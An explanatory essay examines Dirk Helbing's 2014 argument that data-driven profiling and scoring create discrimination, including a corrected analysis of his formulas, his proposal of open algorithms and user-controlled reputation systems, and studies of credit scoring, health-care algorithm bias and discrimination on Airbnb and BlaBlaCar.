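# Dirk Helbing's essay "Big Data Society: Age of Reputation or Age of Discrimination?"

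## The essay and its background

*Big Data Society: Age of Reputation or Age of Discrimination?* (2014) is a short essay by Dirk Helbing, a physicist turned social scientist at ETH Zurich. "Big Data" was the usual name at the time for mining the huge records people leave when they search the web, pay by card or carry a phone. Helbing argues that companies and governments that use these records to sort people will misjudge many of them, and that the resulting disadvantage is a new kind of discrimination. He considers a government regulator as a solution but prefers algorithms that the public can inspect and rating systems that users control.

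Helbing posted the essay on 22 September 2014 on the blog of FuturICT, a research initiative he helped to lead. Springer published it as chapter 10 of his book *Thinking Ahead* (2015), which also includes other posts from that month. One of these is *Big Data: A Powerful New Resource for the 21st Century* (2014), his translation of an article he had written for a Swiss economic policy magazine. The chapter version of *Big Data Society* (2015) has a note about "minor stylistic improvements", which describes the changes fairly. For example, "toxic" innovations became "unhealthy" ones, and Coke on the credit card bill became sweet lemonade. The formulas did not change. One edit slightly changes the meaning. On the blog, Helbing wrote that sorting people might be fine if everybody benefited "on average", and in the book he changed this to "in one way or another".

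### Basic terms

Profiling means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data about that person and similar people. A health insurer profiles a customer when it sees many sugary drinks on their credit card bill and concludes that they will cost more than other customers. Scoring means giving a person a number that determines how they are treated. A bank does this when it turns a customer's years of repayments into a credit score and uses it to set their interest rate. Helbing does not use the word "scoring" in the essay, though loan rates are among his main examples.

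Any such method makes mistakes, which Helbing describes with the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative". A "positive" here is a bad result, as it is in a medical test. A false positive is a person the method wrongly classes as "undesirable", such as a traveller whom border guards stop because his name resembles a suspect's. A false negative is a person it wrongly classes as "desirable", such as a reckless driver who gets cheap car insurance because he has been lucky so far.

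A reputation system collects ratings of products, firms, sources or people and shows others the result. On eBay, buyers rate sellers after a purchase, and later buyers check those ratings before paying. A good reputation also lets sellers charge more. When users rate people, a reputation system comes close to scoring them, and much of Helbing's proposal therefore depends on who chooses the criteria.

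### From traffic jams to FuturICT

Helbing has a doctorate in physics and became known for his models of pedestrian crowds and road traffic. His best-known model treats pedestrians as if forces were pushing them towards their destination and away from walls and each other. He directed the Institute of Transport and Economics at Dresden University of Technology, then moved to ETH Zurich in 2007, where he became a professor of sociology specialising in modelling and simulation.

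Helbing's traffic work shaped his views on politics. In *Google as God?*, Helbing (2013) used crowd disasters and "phantom" traffic jams, which form without an accident, as evidence that a badly designed system will get out of control sooner or later, however well trained and motivated the people in it are. He also noted that supercomputers cannot optimise the traffic lights of a big city in real time, let alone a whole society. He concluded that designers should choose good rules and then let the parts of a system regulate themselves. In the essay, he applies the same idea to data by favouring reputation over regulation.

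FuturICT was his attempt to work on that scale. The proposal summary, *FuturICT* (2012), lists Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, as coordinator and Helbing as scientific coordinator. They planned a platform with three main parts. A "Planetary Nervous System" would gather data from social media, smartphones, sensor networks and public infrastructure. A "Living Earth Simulator" would combine these data with models to run "what if" scenarios for economies, societies and the environment. A "Global Participatory Platform" would open the data, models and methods to everyone. *New Ways to Promote Sustainability and Social Well-Being* (2013), a later description of the project, adds reputation and transparency mechanisms to the participatory platform to encourage responsible use. Helbing was plainly not opposed to large-scale data collection. The participatory platform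 he proposes in the 2014 essay has the same name and much the same purpose as FuturICT's.

The money was to come from the European Commission, which had launched a competition for research "flagships" in 2009. According to Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, 21 projects expressed interest, and in May 2011 six finalists received €1.5 million to develop their proposals. FuturICT was the only finalist from the social sciences, as the Santa Fe Institute noted. It lost on 28 January 2013, when the Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene. Each was to receive €1 billion over ten years, according to *Flagships of Science*, a notice on CORDIS, the Commission's research portal. A much smaller successor, FuturICT 2.0, received European funding from 2017.

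The two leaders explained the defeat differently. Helbing told Swissinfo about a year later that FuturICT had been the newest idea in the field, competing against one project with a Nobel Prize behind it and another with ten years of research. Bishop blamed himself for not finding a clear enough story, and said that the press had focused on privacy and the possible misuse of data. In the introduction to *Thinking Ahead*, Helbing also suggested that perhaps governments had decided against an open project and would fund secret ones instead. He presents this only as a possibility and gives no evidence for it, but says it moved him to write "Google as God?" as a warning over the Easter holidays of 2012. The year must be a mistake, because the Commission made its decision in January 2013 and the article quotes remarks by a CIA officer that the press reported that March.

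### The debate of 2011 to 2014

In the policy debate before Helbing's essay, business and government bodies treated personal data largely as a resource that needed better rules. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011), prepared with the consultancy Bain, described personal data as a new asset class and a new "oil". Its contributors wanted people to hold their data in something like a bank account, under the principles of transparency, trust, control and value. They also distinguished between data that people volunteer, data that others observe, and data that analysts infer, such as credit scores.

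Helbing sat on one of the Forum's advisory councils, and Alex Pentland of MIT, a member of the steering board for the Forum's data project, later wrote an endorsement for Helbing's *Thinking Ahead*. Helbing took the phrase "New Deal on Data", meaning a fair balance between the interests of companies, citizens and the state, from the Forum. The essay credits the phrase to the 2011 report, but a year earlier *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology* (Helbing, 2013) had traced it to an older Forum publication.

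Helbing had already described his own worries in a long paper that he and his ETH colleague Stefano Balietti wrote in May 2011 and posted in a public repository two years later. *Big Data, Privacy, and Trusted Web* (Helbing and Balietti, 2013) lists eighteen reasons why honest people need privacy, and one of these contains the basic idea of the 2014 essay. A driver misses a single payment on a car lease, the system marks him as "insolvent", and he can no longer get the loan that would tide him over. Even somebody who pays off the whole lease early may get a black mark, because the system registers an "interruption of contract". Helbing and Balietti insist that the example is real and hold that no classification of people is ever accurate.

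Other items on the list do not depend on any mistake. Insurers would like to offer cheap contracts to the majority and charge minorities for special risks, which undermines solidarity. If some drivers accept GPS tracking for a lower premium, the rest may eventually have to accept it too or pay more. Helbing and Balietti also feared conformity, and cited a laboratory experiment in which volunteers were paid for good guesses at factual questions. When the volunteers could see each other's guesses, the guesses converged, often to a range that no longer included the right answer. The paper already proposes rating systems with many dimensions, in which users also rate the raters.

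In February 2012 the Obama administration published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights", which NTIA's *White House Unveils New Comprehensive Privacy Blueprint* (2012) announced on behalf of the Commerce Department. CNNMoney (2012) printed its seven principles: individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. They were a template for codes of conduct and not yet law. Helbing liked the document. He quoted its sentence about trust as the basis of the digital economy in *Qualified trust, not surveillance, is the basis of a stable society* (2013), a *Physics Today* article, and again in the essay. But the principles leave a gap where he was most worried. Under "access and accuracy", people may correct inaccurate data, but the customer who paid off his lease early might have found nothing to correct, since his contract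 really had ended ahead of time and the error was in the system's inference.

In the spring of 2013, Helbing was looking for a way to close that gap. In *Google as God?* he complained that computers price loans and insurance by the behaviour of a customer's friends, neighbours and colleagues, using opaque algorithms that do not have to meet any quality standard. On 7 April he sent proposals on data protection to some members of the European Parliament. One was a requirement to record the error rate, including how many users per thousand feel disadvantaged, whenever anyone classifies people by their personal data.

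In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. They revealed surveillance of communications on a scale that Helbing later said had shocked him too. Most of the outcry concerned privacy, but *Ethics Aside, Is NSA's Spy Tool Efficient?* (Bialik, 2013) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that some statisticians had also pointed out that an automated search for something as rare as a terrorist will produce many more false alarms than hits. *Why Mass Surveillance Does Not Work* (Helbing, 2013), posted on the FuturICT blog on 27 June, made the same case using an invented country of 200 million people. It compared mass surveillance to giving everybody a medical test that doctors normally reserve for patients with symptoms. The reprinted essay cites this post where it introduces false positives, so its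 argument about banks and insurers developed at least partly from the earlier argument about surveillance.

His alternative to surveillance also dates from that summer. In *Physics Today* he suggested that reputation systems, "if transparent and properly designed", could help a society regulate itself. In *From Technology-Driven Society* he added that people must control the filters and recommendation mechanisms they use, because the wisdom of crowds fails when somebody manipulates individual decisions.

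### The argument in brief

Helbing argues that the groups data miners want to tell apart overlap in the data, so some people are always misclassified, and in a large population even a small error rate harms many of them. He adds that the results change with the choice of model and with tiny adjustments to its parameters, which makes them more arbitrary than they look. He compares this to the years before the financial crisis, when people relied on risk models without questioning them enough. Societies have worked hard to overcome discrimination by gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and he asks whether they should now extend it to hundreds or thousands of variables just because they can. He demands "informational justice", with quality standards like those for medicines, proper testing, and fair compensation for people whom an algorithm treats unjustly. A government agency could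 enforce this, but he believes that a public store of data and algorithms, combined with better reputation systems, could be more effective. The choice in the title is between an age of discrimination, in which institutions classify people by methods that outsiders cannot check, and an age of reputation, in which the public can also test those methods and rate the companies behind them.

Helbing's main complaint is wrongful classification. A later reader has described the essay as a critique of "social sorting", a sociologists' term for dividing people into categories in order to treat them differently. Helbing does not use the term, and it shifts the emphasis, because social sorting can do harm even when everyone is in the right category. Parts of the essay do concern this kind of harm. Helbing asks whether health insurers will punish people for eating meat or for having neighbours who do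 not jog, and he expects that people with high risks will end up without affordable insurance. But he measures injustice by counting false positives. The essay also does not mention citizen scores, single numbers that rate a person's whole conduct, which he began to criticise in 2015.

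## Helbing's case that sorting people by data creates discrimination

Helbing starts from the overlap between good and bad risks. Some careful drivers have had accidents and some reckless ones have not, so an insurer will misclassify some people wherever it draws the line. If it moves the line to misclassify fewer careful drivers, it will class more reckless ones as good risks.

### Small error rates and large populations

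Helbing illustrates how many people such errors can affect with a hypothetical algorithm that is 99.9% accurate, a figure he considers far too optimistic. If it were applied to 200 million people, it would get 200,000 of them wrong.

The chance that a person flagged by this algorithm is a terrorist depends on how rare terrorists are, and Helbing doesn't give that number. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200 million people are terrorists, and that the algorithm is right 99.9% of the time about terrorists and innocent people alike. It will catch 999 terrorists but also flag 199,999 innocent people, so about 99.5% of those it flags are innocent. A program that never flagged anybody would have a higher overall accuracy, 99.9995%, but would catch no terrorists. Helbing points out that mass screening is controversial in medicine for the same reason, since healthy people may have a breast or prostate removed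 for a cancer they never had.

This argument is somewhat weaker when Helbing applies it to banks and insurers, because bad credit risks are not rare. If 20 million of the 200 million people will default on a loan, the same algorithm will flag 19.98 million of them along with 180,000 reliable borrowers, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are reliable. About as many people are wrongly flagged as before, and each has the same grounds for complaint, but the bank now has good reason to trust the flag.

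Real lenders fall far short of the 99.9% accuracy that Helbing assumes. *Credit Scores*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compared a widely used American credit score with a machine learning model that predicts defaults better. The score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual probability of default, and it was least accurate for people with low scores. Some of these errors favour the borrower, and being placed one category off is less serious than being mistaken for a terrorist.

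Helbing has only indirect evidence for his claim that the results also depend on tiny parameter changes and the choice of model. He cites a study of how noise affects the choice of an investment portfolio and two articles on why so many published research findings are wrong, none of which is about classifying people. The worry is plausible for people near a cut-off, who could land on either side depending on the version of the model, but much less so for people far from it.

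Some of Helbing's examples do not depend on a technical error. A bank may charge a customer more because somebody in the neighbourhood defaulted. Helbing asks whether people will have to leave a multicultural quarter to get a reasonable loan, or put pressure on friends and colleagues whose habits could count against them. The bank's inference may well be right on average, but a reliable borrower still pays more because of what other people did and can do little about it except move.

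### The information box

Companies have little reason to stop doing this, and Helbing tries to show why with some algebra in an "information box" at the end of the essay. He uses these symbols:

- N1 is the number of people the method classes as desirable, and N2 the number it classes as undesirable.
- α is the share of N2 who are false positives, and β is the share of N1 who are false negatives.
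- A is the advantage that each person in N1 receives, and D is the disadvantage that each person in N2 suffers.
- E is any extra damage that the false negatives do to society.

Helbing's α differs from the standard false positive rate, the share of innocent people who get flagged. In the terrorist example, that rate is 0.1%, while α is 99.5%.

A false positive loses A + D, because he should have received A and suffers D instead. A false negative gains A + D in the same way. Helbing adds everything up as follows:

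G = N1[(1 − β)A + β(A + D)]

C = −N2[(1 − α)D + α(D + A)]

B = G − C − E

G is the gain to the people classed as desirable, C is the cost to the others, and B is the overall benefit to society. The company's profit P is a fraction f of the gain, so P = fG. U is the "unjust disadvantage" to the false positives. Helbing gives no formula for U, but each false positive loses A + D and there are αN2 of them, so presumably U = αN2(A + D). When P is smaller than U, he calls the business a "discrimination tragedy".

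In one example, an insurer sorts a million drivers. It offers 950,000 of them a cheap contract that saves each driver 100 euros, and charges the other 50,000 an extra 1,000 euros each. Of the drivers who pay extra, 40% (20,000 people) are careful, while 2% of those with cheap contracts (19,000 people) are reckless. The reckless ones cause 20 million euros of extra damage, and the insurer keeps a tenth of the gain as profit. The gain is 114 million euros and the cost is 52 million, which leaves society with a benefit of 42 million. The unjust loss is 22 million euros and the profit is 11.4 million.

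Helbing's two main tests for a "healthy" use of data are that B must be greater than zero and greater than U. This insurer passes both, but its profit is only about half of the unjust loss, so the result is still a discrimination tragedy. If it charged the flagged drivers an extra 2,500 euros instead of 1,000, it would earn more, 14.25 million euros, while society would lose 4.5 million overall.

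These figures include a correction to Helbing's formula. He defines C as a negative number and then subtracts it, which adds the cost to the benefit. Taken literally, the formula gives the first scheme a benefit of 146 million euros and implies that society does better the more the insurer charges the people it flags. He obviously meant to subtract the size of the cost. He also ends by demanding that αN1 stay below some acceptable threshold, although α is a share of N2. The number of wrongly flagged drivers is αN2, or 20,000, whereas αN1 is 380,000 and does not correspond to any actual group of people. He may have slipped back into the usual definition of a false positive rate. Both mistakes remain in Helbing's book version.

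G has a less obvious problem. Helbing counts the avoided loss D as a gain when a reckless driver escapes the surcharge, but not when a careful driver with the same contract does. This inconsistency is the only reason the insurer's profit rises when it treats the flagged drivers more harshly. A simpler method would add A for each driver with a cheap contract and subtract D for each driver with an expensive one, so that B = N1A − N2D − E. The table compares the two methods, in millions of euros.

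| | Helbing, D = 1,000 | Helbing, D = 2,500 | Plain, D = 1,000 | Plain, D = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 114 | 142.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Cost | 52 | 127 | 50 | 125 |
| Extra damage E | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Benefit B | 42 | −4.5 | 25 | −50 |
| Unjust loss U | 22 | 52 | 22 | 52 |
| Profit P | 11.4 | 14.25 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Helbing's conclusion still holds after the correction. The first scheme still narrowly passes both tests and is still a discrimination tragedy. The second costs society 50 million euros but still earns the insurer 9.5 million. The insurer gets a share of the gain and bears none of the cost, which economists call an externality, so its profit doesn't show whether the scheme does more good than harm.

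Helbing's second test, that B must also exceed U, is harder to defend because it counts the same injustice twice. C already includes the losses of the false positives, so B is what remains after subtracting them. Helbing justifies the test by the need to compensate these people, but there is enough money to do so in full whenever B is above zero.

A different weakness of the discrimination tragedy is that it depends on the company's margin. If the insurer in the first scheme kept a fifth of the gain instead of a tenth, its profit by Helbing's formula would be 22.8 million euros and the scheme would no longer count as a tragedy, although the same 20,000 careful drivers would still pay the surcharge. The insurer cannot compensate them out of its profit of 11.4 million euros, but charging about 23 euros more for each cheap contract would cover the 22 million euros needed. The tragedy is therefore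 about who pays, and a scheme can be one even when society as a whole gains.

Helbing admits that the real values of these quantities are often unknown. He argues that this is a reason for binding standards, because without knowing the values nobody can tell a beneficial application from a harmful one.

### Whether more data means less discrimination

So far this section has compared sorting people by data with a world in which everybody gets the treatment they deserve. It is more realistic to compare it with how people judged each other before they had this data. Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued several years before Helbing's essay that more information about individuals can reduce discrimination, because employers and landlords who know little about an applicant judge by race and sex instead. He developed the theory in *Reputation Nation* (2007) and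 presented some of the evidence in a companion essay, *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2008).

Strahilevitz's best evidence is a survey by the economists Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who asked American employers about their most recent hire for a job that did not require a college degree. Among employers who checked criminal records, 24% had hired an African American, compared with 14.8% of those who did not check. The difference was largest among employers unwilling to hire ex-offenders. Strahilevitz concludes that employers without access to records use race as a stand-in for them, and so punish law-abiding Black men for other people's crimes. This is the same injustice as in Helbing's loan example, but here it comes from too little data. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood is most at risk of unfair treatment from a bank that knows his address but not how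 he repaid his last loan.

A survey like this cannot rule out that employers who run checks differ from the rest in other ways. Strahilevitz also reports two studies that used much the same data to compare American states by how open their criminal records were. One found that open records slightly lowered the employment of young Black men, and the other found higher wages for African Americans where records were open. He thought the data were too noisy to settle the matter.

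Newer evidence from online platforms is stronger. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied BlaBlaCar, a French service where private drivers sell seats on long journeys and passengers see each driver's name, photo and reviews. New drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers, but the gap was small and no longer statistically significant for drivers with more than twenty reviews. To check that the reviews were the cause, they used the French rail strike of 2018, which sent many more passengers to the platform. Drivers who happened to be on the road on strike days collected reviews faster and earned more afterwards, and the effect was 61% larger for minority drivers. On Uber, drivers cancelled more often on passengers whose names were more common among African Americans. Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Using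 Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, found that showing the passenger's rating in larger type eliminated this bias.

The burden of this improvement falls on the people who face the prejudice. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expect a quality of about 3.1 out of 5 from a new minority driver, although the average rating after the ride is 4.9. To overcome this low expectation, minority newcomers set their prices 7.2% below the most profitable level, compared with 4.7% for other newcomers, and also put in more effort.

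Strahilevitz's argument holds only if people who discriminate because they lack information clearly outnumber those who do it out of hostility, and if the information is fairly accurate. Later research casts some doubt on the first condition. Zatz, a law professor at UCLA, and two co-authors found that employers who reject people with criminal records mostly do so because they stigmatise anybody with a record, not because they are weighing the risk of a repeat offence or a lawsuit. Open criminal records may then help Black applicants without a record while shutting out those with one, whatever the offence.

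Strahilevitz discusses a case almost the same as Helbing's traveller at the border. Airline agents tried five times within a week to stop Senator Edward Kennedy from boarding because his name resembled an alias of a suspected terrorist. Strahilevitz proposes adding birthdates and other identifiers to the records. That works when a record is wrong, but it doesn't help a customer whose data are correct and whose behaviour is wrongly predicted. Background checks and reviews record what a particular person has done, whereas much of the sorting Helbing objects to relies on guesses about a person from what similar people have done. Strahilevitz is right about a bank that replaces postcodes with repayment records, but Helbing's objection holds if the bank uses both.

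### Scoring before computers

Gert Wagner, a German economist, doubts that any of this is new. In his chapter of Gapski and Packard's *Super-Scoring?* (2021), a German collection on the rating of people, he describes age, sex and wealth as scores that societies have used for centuries or longer. In ancient Greece, soldiers had to supply their own weapons and horses, so only the rich could become officers, whatever their ability. Farming families used birth order, usually leaving the land to the eldest son.

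Wagner judges a score by how well it predicts, whether people can see how it works, whether they can reasonably avoid it, and whether they can influence it. He argues that drivers generally accept that car insurers charge more after an accident because the rule is transparent and probably makes people drive more carefully. A credit score is harder to avoid, so he wants the law to regulate it. Societies can also choose not to use a score that predicts well. For example, German private health and life insurers charged men and women different premiums until the law forced them to stop.

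Wagner shares Helbing's concern about false alarms in medical screening, but he does not treat discrimination as a statistical category. He thinks it becomes more likely the further a score's use is from the purpose it suits. Sex, for example, predicts who can bear children, but for centuries it also determined who could vote. By this standard, a score can discriminate without misclassifying anybody. Helbing's formulas cannot capture this, because U would be zero for a perfectly accurate method, indicating no injustice.

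The long history of scoring does not make it harmless. Sex is one of Wagner's oldest examples, and discrimination based on it lasted for centuries and has not fully disappeared. His examples are better evidence that governments can control scoring when they want to. He also argues that they can do this even when the software is opaque, because an inspector can run test cases through an algorithm and check the results, just as one can test a lemonade without knowing the recipe.

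### Bias learned from past data

Helbing expects that predicting who will lose from data mining will be as hard as predicting winners and losers on the stock market. This is probably the biggest gap in his argument, because an algorithm that learns from past data can repeatedly disadvantage the same groups. His question about multicultural neighbourhoods comes close to this point, but he does not pursue it.

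Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year, the same number as in Helbing's example. The researchers studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, where patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8. Without this bias, the Black share of the patients selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

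The program could produce this result without using race. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the program therefore rated them as healthier.

An audit based on Helbing's formulas could easily have missed this bias. Calculating α and β requires knowing which class each person really belongs to, and an auditor who took costs as the truth would have found that the program predicted them quite well. The fault was in choosing to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it only because they had the program's inputs and predictions together with the patients' later health records. Companies rarely give outsiders that much, which supports Helbing's demand for openness. What happened next supports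 Wagner's view that scoring can be governed. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and illness. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Errors in credit scoring are not spread evenly either. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores are less reliable for historically under-served groups, mainly because these borrowers have "thin" files with few past loans or cards. According to Stanford HAI, the models they tuned to minority and low-income borrowers hardly helped, whereas richer data could remove about half of the gap in accuracy. The machine learning model in *Credit Scores*, however, did improve predictions for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data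 better.

Both studies trace the problem to the quality of the data. Lenders make the most errors about the people they know least about, which favors Strahilevitz's argument over Helbing's. The studies also show a flaw in using a single α as a quality standard, since an average can hide differences between groups. An insurer with an α of 40% may be wrong about 30% of the people it flags in one group and 60% in another.

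More recent work suggests that newer kinds of lender have not solved the problem. Gies College of Business (2025), at the University of Illinois, describes a study of American mortgage data from 2018 to 2023 that compared approval rates, interest rates and fees at large banks, small banks, credit unions, online "fintech" lenders and other non-bank lenders. No type of lender consistently eliminated racial and ethnic disparities. These disparities do not by themselves prove that a lender misjudged anybody, so this is weaker evidence than the hospital study. Gies also describes a second study, which found biases in the scorecards themselves. One of its authors wants lenders to recalibrate their models and audit them continually.

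## His remedy: open algorithms and reputation systems that users control

Helbing imagines that a regulator would write detailed rules, certify algorithms and punish companies that break the rules. He prefers public tests and ratings to such "complicated legal and executive procedures". But ratings cannot enforce the binding standards he asks for in his information box.

### Why he prefers reputation to a regulator

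Helbing hardly defends this preference in the essay, but a year earlier, in *Economics 2.0* (Helbing, 2013), he argued that top-down regulation is expensive, slows innovation and works less well as systems become more complex. His main example compares three ways of controlling traffic lights. A control centre plans for average traffic, but the number of cars waiting at a light varies about as much as the average itself, so the plan often fits badly. If each junction minimises its own waiting times instead, traffic flows well until the roads get busy, and then queues spill back and block neighbouring junctions. The best results came from adding a second rule, which makes each junction clear a queue as soon as it reaches a critical length.

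This example supports his case less than he thinks, because an engineer installs the second rule at every junction and no junction profits from breaking it, whereas an insurer may well profit from breaking a rule that protects the drivers it misclassifies. Helbing (2013), in *A New Kind of Economy is Born*, conceded that self-regulation "does not mean that everyone can choose the rules he likes". He expected reputation to put pressure on companies to follow the rules, because most of them care about their good name.

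### One loan offer, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She has always paid on time, but several of her neighbours have defaulted, and her record shows an "interruption of contract" because she paid off a car lease early.

In Helbing's system, the bank would already have uploaded its scoring program to the Global Participatory Platform, a public store, similar to an app store, where people and companies can share data, algorithms and ratings, either free or for a fee. The program would be an executable file, which outsiders can run without seeing the source code. Scientists and citizens would run it on stored personal data to check that discrimination stays below "commonly accepted thresholds". For example, they could change only the postcode in an application and see whether the interest rate changes. The platform would encrypt the data and preferably spread it over many places.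 It would release statistics but refuse any query that violated people's consent.

Testing the effect of a postcode is fairly easy, but measuring the share of false positives is much harder, because even the bank doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Testers could look at flagged customers who got a loan at a higher rate, or at similar people who borrowed elsewhere, but neither group exactly matches the rejected applicants. Helbing also doesn't explain who would set the thresholds, or what would happen to a bank that exceeded them or refused to upload anything.

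The applicant would then open her personal data purse, an account holding the data that companies have collected about her. She could correct false entries, add a comment explaining the early repayment, and decide who may use the data and for what purpose. Each use would trigger tiny payments to her and to the company that collected the data. Her control might be limited in practice, because a bank could treat a refusal to share data as a bad sign. Helbing describes the same problem for drivers who refuse GPS tracking.

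Before signing a contract with a bank, a customer would check its reputation. Helbing wants the reputation system to separate three kinds of feedback. Another customer's report that the bank raised his rate after six months counts as a fact if it links to evidence such as the contract. Praise from a broker who earns a commission counts as an advertisement. Everything else counts as an opinion. People could post anonymously, under a pseudonym or under their real names.

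She would also choose a filter to sort this feedback. A consumer group might offer one that ranks lenders by how they treat people in poor neighbourhoods and ignores anonymous posts. She could change it to give her friends' opinions more weight, then share her version for others to use and rate. Users would rate the raters too, so that spammers lose influence. Helbing expects good filters to spread and improve by a kind of evolution. He also suggests filters for controversial or surprising news, because he fears that recommendations chosen by companies will reduce socio-diversity, the variety of people and ideas in a society.

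If the ratings are bad, she can go to another bank, and if enough people do the same, the first bank has a reason to stop using postcodes. But a bank that considers her neighbourhood a bad risk may be glad to lose her, and its other customers have little reason to complain. The insurer in the earlier example wrongly surcharged only 2% of its drivers, so its average rating would probably be excellent. A filter could show the ratings of the surcharged drivers separately, but most of them would not know whether the insurer had misjudged them.

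The platform therefore provides only part of Helbing's informational justice. It makes testing possible but relies on standards already existing. It has no mechanism for compensation, since people receive the small payments from the data purse for the use of their data, whether or not the bank judges them correctly.

### Keeping the ratings honest

Most of this design dates back to at least 2010, when Helbing and Balietti proposed a new file format for the web in *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises*. Every file would carry a label such as "factual information", "advertisement" or "opinion". Users would rate files on several criteria and also rate each other's ratings. The paper covers cheating in more detail than the 2014 essay does. People can praise themselves under many pseudonyms, or escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name. To prevent this, a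 public office would give everybody a single virtual identity linked to all their pseudonyms. Unmasking somebody would require the keys of two thirds of the responsible authorities.

Helbing and Balietti also wanted the system to check reputations for consistency. At random times, it would compare how several randomly chosen partners and some independent outsiders rated the same pseudonym. If the ratings roughly agreed, the reputation was probably genuine. If they differed widely, perhaps because a circle of friends had been praising one of its members, the system would monitor that pseudonym more closely.

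These checks fit badly with the pluralism Helbing wants. If communities judge by different values, a person may honestly have a high reputation in one and a low one in another, and the checks would flag this as suspicious. *How to Create an Innovation Accelerator* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010), a plan for scientific journals in which articles, authors and referees are rated, has the same problem. Algorithms would look for raters whose patterns differ from everybody else's, and the system could reduce a manipulator's weight to zero. A scientist who disagrees with the majority might look much like a manipulator. The 2014 essay does not include the consistency checks and relies mainly on ratings of raters.

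Helbing and Balietti acknowledged that some journals had already tried several features of their journal plan with limited success, mainly because few readers rate or comment. They proposed rewarding active contributors with earlier access to articles, more rating points and more weight as referees. This would probably produce more ratings, but it would also give a small group of enthusiasts more influence over everyone else's reputation.

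By 2013 Helbing was putting more emphasis on user choice. In *Economics 2.0* he insisted that individuals, not companies or other institutions, should decide what counts as a good reputation. This makes it harder to manipulate all users at once, but each user has to find a filter that works.

### Whether people should see each other's opinions

Helbing bases his scientific argument for pluralism on the guessing experiment he had already used to defend privacy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, including Helbing, reported it in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders had occurred in Switzerland in 2006. The students gave five successive estimates for each question and earned nothing for agreeing with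 the others. They learned nothing about the others' guesses on two of the questions, saw the group's average after each round on another two, and saw everybody's guesses on the other two.

Seeing other guesses greatly reduced the variety of answers without significantly reducing the group's error. The students also became more confident. An outsider who saw their final guesses might have trusted the agreement among them too much.

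The experiment is good evidence that agreement can be misleading, but it doesn't show that people always judge better alone. Part of the problem was the use of the mean, which a few enormous guesses pulled up to 838 for the murder question, when the true figure was 198. The geometric mean, which gives such guesses less weight, was 174. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) also cites earlier work in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from their group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain such conflicting results. Unequal influence among members tended to improve a group's estimates when the first guesses included a few extreme values, while equal influence worked better when those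 guesses were spread more evenly around the middle.

No single design for sharing opinions is therefore best for every question. This supports Helbing's wish for many filters, but not his belief that independent judgement is generally better. His suggestion of a filter that favours the opinions of friends and family also conflicts with that belief, because it makes their judgements less independent. If they all share a mistaken view of a bank, the filter will reinforce it.

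### What reviews did on Airbnb

Airbnb, a website where people rent out rooms and homes, offers a more practical test of reputation. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent inquiries to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities. The inquiries came from twenty invented guests who had no photographs and differed only in their names. Hosts accepted about 50% of inquiries from guests with distinctively white names and 42% of those from guests with distinctively African American names. The names may also have suggested a difference in social class, so race may not explain the whole gap.

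Hosts with many reviews discriminated too. This casts doubt on Helbing's idea that ratings will discipline companies. Only guests who stayed with a host can review that host, so the reviews leave out anyone the host turned away. A bank's customers would likewise know little about the people it refused.

Reviews of guests worked much better. Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018, which they summarised for the Cato Institute. In the first, hosts accepted 47.9% of guests with white-sounding names and 28.8% of those with African American-sounding names when the guests had no reviews. After a single positive review, the rates were 56.2% and 58.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Lukewarm and blank reviews also reduced the gap. When guests only described themselves as tidy and friendly, those with white-sounding names were still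 12.8 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

*Reducing Discrimination with More Information* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the study, concludes that few hosts discriminate out of dislike and most do so because they lack information. The blank reviews make this less certain, because they contained nothing about the guest's behaviour and hosts may have been responding to somebody else having accepted the guest. Guests also need a first booking to get a review. At the acceptance rates in the first experiment, that booking would take a white newcomer about two requests on average and a Black newcomer about three and a half.

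Like the earlier findings from BlaBlaCar, the study supports the idea that reputation helps newcomers after their first booking. But in the study hosts rate people, whereas Helbing mostly wants people to rate companies. A change in the rules might do more to reduce discrimination. Edelman and colleagues point out that sites such as Expedia leave little room for discrimination because sellers commit in advance to accepting any buyer. This protects guests starting with their first booking, and nobody has to rate them.

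### Who controls the filters

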